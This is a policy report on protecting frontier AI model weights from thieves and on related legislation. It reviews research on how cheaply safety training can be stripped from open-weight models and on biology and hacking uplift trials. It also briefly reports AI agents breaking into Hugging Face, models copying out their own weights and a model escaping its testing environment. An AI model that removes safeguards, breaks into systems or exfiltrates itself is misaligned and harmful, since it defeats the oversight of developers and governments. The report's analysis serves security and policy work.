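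A company worried about bribery or blackmail may want to know about its employees' debts, travel and foreign contacts, even if it only wants to protect the weights. But it can at least tell staff in advance what they may discuss and with whom. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do that for work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations.

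## Experiments on what a model without safeguards adds

A terrorist group with a leaked frontier model would gain little if the model kept refusing its requests or gave answers no better than a web search. Outsiders can't experiment on a stolen frontier model, so researchers test refusals on open-weight models and test usefulness mostly by asking volunteers to attempt harmless versions of dangerous work.

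### How easily the safeguards come off

In 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists this among several similar results from the period. One team needed only about a hundred training examples, and another removed a closed model's protections through its developer's paid customisation service.

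Models have since grown far larger, which makes their refusals harder to remove. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reviews the evidence in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point. He reports that researchers have still removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and that people have done the same to other large open-weight models within days of release.

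Hadley's organisation also tested how readily 27 models help terrorists, grading nearly 2,500 answers to requests for such help. Outsiders had removed the safety training from two of the models, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

The other models weren't very strict either. Across the whole sample, only 57 per cent of answers were full refusals, and another 15 per cent began with a warning but still supplied the content. Compliance rose from 17 per cent when the tester stated a wish to cause harm to 42 per cent when the tester claimed to be a researcher. Each test was a single message, so a persistent user would probably have got more. A terrorist with a plausible cover story could therefore already get a good deal of help from a model with its safeguards on, although he would risk being noticed on a developer's own service.

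Removing a model's safeguards can also damage it. Hadley cites studies in which the modified models performed worse or behaved differently in ways unrelated to refusal, and he says the effect on frontier-scale models is uncertain. A stolen model may be only a few months ahead of the best free one, so a large loss in performance would leave a thief with nothing better than he could have downloaded.

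Developers could measure the effect of losing safeguards before they publish a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends judging open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious retraining. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer published an attempt to strip its own safeguards. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2025, when it retrained gpt-oss before release to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. It reported that the retrained model was still less capable than its closed model o3. According to Hadley, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, nobody outside the company could say what would remain once someone removed the model's refusals.

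### Attempts to make removal harder

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes researchers' attempts to build safeguards that survive retraining. These methods embed the safeguards more deeply, so that removing them would take an amount of work closer to training the model again. So far the methods have proved fragile. One of them, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but it has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and as few as ten unrelated training examples have been enough to bring it back. Even a model that has lost the knowledge may be able to use it again if the user puts the missing information into the prompt.

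Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text with material about dangerous biology removed. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of that material, with no measurable loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering hinders a novice more than someone who already has the right papers. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

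Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger model, to limit hacking skill instead of biology knowledge. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill came from security material in its general training data and from security exercises later in training, and it cut both. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and allowed it three attempts to exploit each one. According to Maier, a version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent.

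The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which is also free to download, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Moonshot tested the model as released, so its results don't show how much skill further training would restore.

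This is early evidence on whether filtering training data can remove a model's skill at attacking computers without removing its skill at defending them, a question Casper and colleagues left open. Moonshot kept ordinary programming data, and a model that is very good at programming can apparently work out much of how to attack computers. Knowledge about a particular pathogen is probably easier to leave out, since it appears in fewer documents.

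Filtering limits the harm from a theft only if the developer of the stolen model used it. Companies that keep their weights private have less reason to filter, because they can block harmful requests on their own servers and some of their customers are drug researchers or security teams who need the knowledge. A stolen closed model may well contain more dangerous material than an open model that was released carefully.

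### Biology trials with novices

If safeguards come off fairly easily, the argument depends on how much the model helps without them. Early experiments found little effect. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well, using models available in the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in quality. Those models are now several generations old, and a trial with 15 teams could easily miss a moderate effect.

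The largest laboratory trial so far provides much better evidence. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked without a teacher and could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that laboratories use in gene therapy. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

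In the table, P is the chance of seeing a gap at least this favourable to the models if they actually made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Grew healthy cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew healthy cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |
| Completed all three core tasks, as the researchers had assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% | – |
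| Completed all three core tasks, as outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% | – |

The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. Only four people with the models and five without completed all three core tasks, far fewer than anyone had expected.

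The trial had so few successes that it provides little evidence about rare but important effects. The models' true effect could be anything from dividing the success rate on the core tasks by four to multiplying it by 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with the models than without them reached a later stage. In cell culture, people with the models succeeded about six days sooner. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

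The chat logs partly explain why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People who used the models more did no better than people who used them less. Forty per cent never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells better by watching than by reading.

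Results were very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

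Ten of the 57 participants answered most of the shorter questions, switching between the two conditions, while the other 47 each typically did one programming task. This is a small sample for such a large estimate, and the participants knew which condition they were in. But even the lower end of the range is well above any effect found in the laboratory trial. So far, models have improved people's ability to find the right answer much more than their ability to carry it out in a laboratory.

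Trials of attack planning fall somewhere between the two. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial on the steps needed to acquire a biological weapon, in which the measured uplift was 2.53 times compared with internet access alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that such company trials were small, often with eight to ten participants.

Gupta's own team at Amazon ran a larger trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree. They planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used a model from the start, another worked without one, and a third planned alone and then revised the plan with a model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. The models sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's in all four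 areas, but the team confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons.

### Hacking needs fewer trials

Human trials of AI help with hacking are harder to find. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one IT professional who had never entered a hacking competition. With an AI tool, the participant could plan an approach early on and became more confident, but a study of one person can't show how much the tool added.

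Trials with human participants matter less for hacking than for biology, because a model can do the hacking itself. Running an exploit requires no manual skill or laboratory. Ament and colleagues spent about $1,000 for each working Firefox attack that GLM-5.3 produced, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. Testing the model alone is therefore a reasonable guide to what a thief could do with it.

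These tests also show what a stolen model would add to a free one. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and the UK's AISI compared Kimi K3, a free model, with leading American closed models. The closed models ran without their system-level safeguards, roughly as a thief would run them. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running the attacker's own code. The strongest closed models reached it on 20 tasks on average, according to TechInformed. In a simulated 32-step attack on a network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5.

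In the summer of 2026, a gang with stolen weights could have done things that it couldn't have done with any free model. That advantage may have shrunk since. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test, but that test differs from the governments' tests, and the closed models have improved too.

### Are materials and skill the real obstacle?

Sceptics of the terrorist argument say that lack of information was never the main obstacle to making a biological or chemical weapon. An attacker also needs equipment, controlled materials, practical skill and a motive for a kind of attack that most violent people never attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see these barriers as significant for novices.

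Their best historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that had a lot of money, trained scientists, its own chemical plant and several years to work. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where it killed 13 people and injured thousands. The subway sarin was impure and the attackers spread it crudely, so far fewer people died than the cult had hoped. The cult also attempted several biological attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax, which caused no known deaths.

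If a rich organisation with scientists managed only this, a few amateurs with a chatbot look much less dangerous. The laboratory trial seems to support that conclusion. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, materials at hand and no need to avoid the police, yet 144 of the 153 failed to complete the core tasks.

But Aum failed partly because it lacked knowledge. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 came from a strain used in animal vaccines, which is harmless to people. A competent adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes, and models are strongest at giving that kind of advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test of practical virology questions on which the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent in their own areas of expertise.

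The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Aum's scientists had this kind of training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much the models helped, but nearly everyone in their trial was a beginner, so it had little chance of detecting a difference. A trial of beginners may leave out the people a leaked model would help most.

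A lack of hands-on skill may also become less of an obstacle. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology and programming tasks, leading models matched or beat experts, and an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the research centre GovAI expects agents to let more people use specialist design tools and thinks models may eventually automate laboratory work. An attacker would still need the robot, the supplies and a company willing to sell them, so screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop attackers even after a model had helped them.

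Experiments can't test the part of the sceptics' case that concerns terrorists' intent. In an earlier CTC Sentinel article, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware meets those criteria, and that no provider can see who is using it or cut them off.

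His argument applies better to a small model than to a frontier one. A group would need at least twenty H200 chips to run Kimi K3, which is neither cheap nor simple. Hadley replies that this barrier disappears once somebody hosts a model without safeguards as an online service in a country that tolerates it.

Hadley's organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases show that violent people use AI, but not that it made the attacks possible or deadlier. Hadley also doesn't suggest that any of the attackers needed stolen weights, and a terrorist satisfied with the tools he already has poses little threat to an AI company's servers.

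### What these experiments leave out

The laboratory trial could not ask novices to make a dangerous virus, because that would be reckless and might be illegal. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers therefore use harmless substitutes. These may obscure the steps that matter most. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain materials and set up equipment without attracting attention. A model might help considerably with planning those steps, or the steps might defeat almost everyone even with a model's help.

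The volunteers differed from terrorists too. They were mostly undergraduates, paid by the hour, who could work on the problem only during sessions. A committed group could spend years on it, recruit a trained biologist and learn to use the models properly. But it would also have to work in secret, and some of its members might not be able to pass a college chemistry course. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

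Trials also report averages, but one success is enough for a disaster. Five people with only internet access completed the core tasks in eight weeks. The tasks were separate, partly simplified and well short of making a weapon, but the result shows that a few beginners are much more able than the rest. If a model mainly helped those few, the average would barely change.

Nearly all the trials also use the wrong baseline for a question about theft. They compare a model with the internet alone, but a terrorist's gain from stolen weights depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best free one.

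Reflection, an American developer, used the better comparison when it tested its model Beam before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Experts graded the plans against 14 requirements. With ten people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, where the average person in one group outscores about nine in ten people in the other. The trial involved no laboratory work, so a plan that scored well might still have failed in practice.

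The most serious limit of these experiments is probably their age. The studies of removing safeguards used open models, which are weaker than the models worth stealing. The biology trials used closed models with few or no filters, which are closer to what a thief would have, but those models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. They finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GovAI would like a new trial every six months and thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run one, more than the cost.

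Companies can't wait for those trials before deciding how well to guard their weights, because by the time a trial shows that a model helps novices make a virus, the dangerous weights will already be on their servers. GovAI advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Hacking tests already show that a stolen model could let a terrorist do something he otherwise could not. The biology experiments have not shown this, but they still give companies a reason to prepare.

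## What laws and official documents say the threat is

A law can require developers to protect model weights with or without naming who might steal them. European officials listed non-state attackers, insiders and the models themselves as possible threats. California's legislators wrote of "internal or external parties", while the main federal bill of 2026 does not specify anyone.

The threats named in these documents are some evidence of which reasons for guarding weights have reached the people who write the rules. The evidence is indirect, because drafters borrow wording from one another, and a sponsor can tell voters that a bill defends against China even if its text names no country.

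### Europe and the American states

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article that sets this duty mentions no attacker. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists what developers should consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft.

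In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign voluntarily as a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires each developer to decide which attackers its defences should stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats" and any others it expects. A developer therefore has to include foreign governments only if it expects them to attack.

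The Code's measures against insiders also cover a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages the company's work, the kind of threat that OpenAI's test agents raised a year later. Developers have five days to report a serious security breach, including one by their own model. An earlier draft would have required RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop ransomware gangs and insiders. The final text instead lets each developer choose measures that meet its own security goal.

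A developer doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk to theft, and it could take effect within months. Open-weight models catch up more slowly in hacking than in general ability, so whether a model is exempt can depend heavily on which abilities the developer compares.

The European wording is useful evidence because the EU has no American lead to protect. But the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of the member states, so the Commission had a legal reason to leave foreign spies to national governments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach their duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

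California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

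Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a gang or a foreign agency copied a model and used it quietly, the theft alone would not require a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies this requirement of actual harm as one difference between the state laws and the first federal draft.

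SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to public safety. This covers reports to officials and managers, so it would do little to protect someone who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR.

New York's RAISE Act was originally more specific. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights, and called for protection against "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

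The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, published by Rep. Trahan's office in July 2026, lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as a closely related state statute that the bill would override.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require that somebody be hurt for an incident to count.

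On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, based on the draft's provisions on frontier models. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework that includes "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

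The bill treats accessing, copying or changing a frontier model's weights without authorisation as a critical safety incident, whoever does it and whether or not anyone gets hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, which might matter if a company misses a theft or keeps quiet about it. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

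The bill's definition of catastrophe follows California's closely but adds cyber weapons. The bill covers risk from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as from its use, so a company couldn't ignore a dangerous model just because it was unreleased. Because of the word "nonpublic", developers could still publish weights, but doing so can count as a substantial modification of the model, and the developer would have to release its risk assessments at the same time.

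The choice of baseline caused trouble in the biology trials, and the FRONTIER Act also specifies one. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find much the same thing in public sources other than AI models. Most trials likewise used the internet as the comparison. A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model by pointing out that a free one gives the same answer. However, the clause on weapons covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a company's lawyers could argue that help from a free model is publicly available.

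In June, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted a narrower House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would decide which models it covers. Their developers would have seven days to report unauthorised access to weights, theft, or any attempted theft with a credible chance of success. They would also have to report signs that a model outside a testing environment was trying to copy out its own weights. Each report would include any "known or suspected threat actor", a phrase that could mean a spy, a gang or an employee. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day.

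Reports of failed attempts would help show how many people have tried to steal weights. The public would learn little, though, because Moran's bill would keep the reports confidential and notify only congressional leaders and committee chairs. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress anonymised totals every year from 2028.

The Discord group that used Claude Mythos in 2026 did not reach its weights, so neither bill's weight provision clearly applies. If OpenAI's agents had used one of the passwords they read on 19 July to open a file of weights, both bills would have required a report. California's law, which was already in force, would not have required one for access to the weights without an injury.

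None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9925 was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had wanted a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models in response to the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

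Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, although he and Trahan are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford count two other proposals as serious. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Unlike the July bill, none of these three would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends in early January, when any bill it hasn't passed lapses and Democrats take control.

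### Official texts about foreign adversaries

A Biden administration rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It treated the threat as depending on where the weights went, so the destination largely determined whether a company needed a licence. It exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

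Two months later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose subtitle begins "Winning the Race". The plan names threats other than foreign spies. It recommends that the Defense Department and other agencies help companies protect their AI from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others", but puts no duty on developers. Its stronger language is limited to data centres that handle military and intelligence work, which must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This division resembles RAND's scale, with ordinary commercial models facing a mix of attackers and a few sites facing the strongest states.

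The annual defence act for 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, including model weights. These requirements must cover risks including insiders, tampering and theft. The act significantly affects how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The yearly bill also carries much of Congress's China policy. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) lists the Indo-Pacific provisions in the versions for 2027, which Congress was still considering in October.

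An executive order issued around the start of June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The framework may in practice affect developers more than any bill, but outsiders can't tell which thieves it is meant to guard against.

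A White House accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covers safety more broadly. The companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews will follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The most explicit complaints about China come from sponsors of a bill that would protect AI companies rather than regulate them. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks (CATS) Act would let these companies share information about security threats without breaking antitrust law. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, presents it mainly as a response to distillation by foreign AI companies. Schiff's statement opens by accusing China of stealing American advances, and Senator Jim Banks refers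 to "Communist China".

The table compares the texts by whom and what they cover.

| Text | Who might take the weights | Harm in view | Duty on developers | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Non-state attackers, insiders, the model itself, others the developer expects | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, mass manipulation | Set a security goal and meet it; report breaches within five days | Act binding, Code voluntary |
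| California SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Publish security practices; report a theft only if it injures someone | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's final wording | Close to California's | Similar, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nobody in particular | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Publish security practices; report any unauthorised access within 72 hours | Not passed; revised in November |
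| AI Incident Reporting Act | Any "threat actor", or the model itself | Danger to national security or public safety | Report thefts and serious attempts within seven days | Not passed |
| AI Action Plan | Hackers, insiders "and others"; states, for government data centres | Loss of American AI innovations | None | Policy, not law |
| Defence act for 2026 | Insiders, thieves, people who tamper | Risks to the military | Contractors must meet the Pentagon's requirements once it sets them | In force |
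| CATS Act | Mainly foreign adversaries, in its sponsors' account | Stolen technology, misuse | None; it permits companies to share information | Introduced July 2026 |

### How much neutral wording proves

Most of these texts treat a thief from a ransomware gang the same way as one from a Chinese ministry. There could be several mundane reasons for this, so it doesn't necessarily show that lawmakers accept the case for protecting weights from every kind of thief.

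The New York and federal texts partly follow California's 2025 law, SB 53, so the three are not fully independent judgements of the threat. The federal FRONTIER Act repeats SB 53's phrase "unauthorized modification or transfer", and New York dropped its own more detailed list to be closer to California. The federal drafters also cut the words "by internal or external parties", which were the passage's only mention of insiders. The cut probably changes nothing in law, since an employee's transfer can be as unauthorised as a hacker's.

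Another explanation is that a reporting rule works badly if it depends on who the thief is. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. If companies had to report only break-ins by foreign spies, or only those by criminals, Hugging Face would have been unsure for days whether it had to report anything. A lawmaker who worries only about China would therefore have good reason to write a rule that covers any thief, because it would apply to Chinese theft without anyone having to prove who did it.

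American prosecutors can seek up to 15 years in prison for someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, but only 10 for ordinary trade secret theft, because the beneficiary affects how much blame the thief deserves. The AI bills instead regulate the potential victim, who needs much the same precautions against attackers of similar strength, whoever they work for.

The House sent H.R. 9925 to its commerce and science committees, which write rules for industries, while the armed services and intelligence committees handle hostile states. If a bill doesn't mention China, that may mostly reflect which committees its sponsors sit on.

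The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also spoke of competition. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Obernolte promised that the United States would remain the global leader in AI, and Trahan promised that the bill would not slow the innovation that keeps America competitive. Erin Houchin of Indiana cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, then said the country needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries". None of the six sponsors quoted there named China or mentioned stolen weights.

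The CATS Act came out on the same day, and its lead sponsors promoted it as protection against Communist China. Obernolte, Trahan and Moran, who wrote the neutral bills, all cosponsored it. They may see the two aims as compatible, or they may use whatever argument suits the bill. Supporters of the CATS Act also used both kinds of argument. One trade group praised it for covering weapons and loss of control along with foreign adversaries, and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety, named "a foreign adversary stealing a frontier model" as one of the worst threats.

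The definitions of harm in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are better evidence of the threat lawmakers had in mind than the absence of named thieves, because the drafters had to choose the definitions. Both cover deaths, injuries and property damage from weapons, unsupervised attacks and models that escape control. They don't include a rival state's gain from a stolen model, so a Chinese company that used stolen weights to undercut an American developer would not cause a catastrophe under either text. The federal bill also expressly excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from its definition of property. Lawmakers concerned mainly with the technology race would probably have defined harm differently.

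Moran's bill is closer to a mixture of the arguments about terrorists and China. It would make developers report capabilities that could help people build weapons they couldn't otherwise build, which is the argument about terrorists. It would also make them report a model that can speed up AI research on its own, if that could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. The China argument is strongest for that kind of model.

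Mentions of insiders and self-copying are also hard to explain as habit, since someone had to decide to add them. The Trump administration's plan for winning an AI race includes insiders among the threats, and a Texas Republican's bill covers a model that copies its own weights without authorization. Even the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which leaders of the House committee on competition with China introduced in June 2025, defines the thieves as states and "other highly resourced actors", and lists insiders as one way they might gain access. That wording would cover a well-funded ransomware gang, but not a lone employee who posts the weights because he thinks they should be freely available.

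## Whether officials are persuaded

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote a bill that doesn't name a potential thief, and cosponsored another that its backers promoted as protection against Communist China. The two bills don't show which reason persuaded them, and perhaps both did. To find out, someone would have to present officials with one reason at a time and see what they do.

### What a fair test would need

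A researcher could test which reasons persuade officials by sending many of them the same request, for example that developers of the most capable models must reach RAND's SL3 within a year, and varying only the reason given. Some letters would warn that Chinese spies might steal the weights, and others would warn about a ransomware gang, a disgruntled employee, terrorists, or the weights spreading to anyone at all. The researcher would have to assign the reasons at random. Lobbyists normally pick the argument they expect a particular official to like, so a hawk who backs the request after hearing about China might have backed it anyway.

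The response should also require some commitment from the official, such as cosponsoring a bill or putting money in a budget, rather than just ticking "agree" on a questionnaire.

The main difficulty is that there are few officials to ask. The table shows how large the gap in support between two reasons must be for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, assuming the study compares five reasons and roughly half the officials support the request.

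| Who answers | Officials per reason | Smallest gap the study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| All 535 members of Congress | 107 | 19 percentage points |
| One in five members of Congress | 21 | 43 percentage points |
| One in five of about 7,400 state legislators | 296 | 12 percentage points |

Even if every member of Congress replied, the study would probably be too small to detect a ten-point advantage for the China argument. There are enough state legislators for a reasonable test, but they don't deal with foreign spies, so the China argument may affect them less.

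Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a partly similar experiment, published in 2023. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy, randomly varying whether the message told a story or gave expert information, and tracked who engaged with it. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information. The experiment shows that a trial with real legislators is feasible, but it didn't compare messages about different thieves, and opening an email about AI is very different from voting for a costly security rule. Polls of the general public can't replace such a trial, because they measure what voters like, not what officials will do.

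### Briefing lawmakers in Britain

ControlAI, a group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, briefs British lawmakers and has reported how they react. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, wrote in 2025 that the group had briefed more than 70 members of the national and devolved parliaments in about half a year, and that most knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's campaign statement, which warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and calls for binding regulation.

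These lawmakers signed a warning about AI that does not mention foreign theft, so a case for regulation can win some support without China. But lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more curious or more worried than their colleagues. The British parliaments have about 1,700 members, so 100 signatories are roughly 6 per cent of them. ControlAI also had no reason to try the China argument on half its audience, so that argument's effect on the number of signatures is unknown. And ControlAI asked for regulation in general, so a lawmaker who signed has not agreed that a company should spend heavily to stop an employee from copying its model weights.

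### Bessent's protocol

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the argument about criminals and terrorists as his reason for talks with China. On 14 May 2026, while President Trump was meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would discuss best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor.

It isn't clear whether he meant weights. To "get a hold of" a model could mean copying its weights or merely using it, as the Discord group had done with Claude Mythos a few weeks earlier. A protocol for checking customers' identities would address only the second problem.

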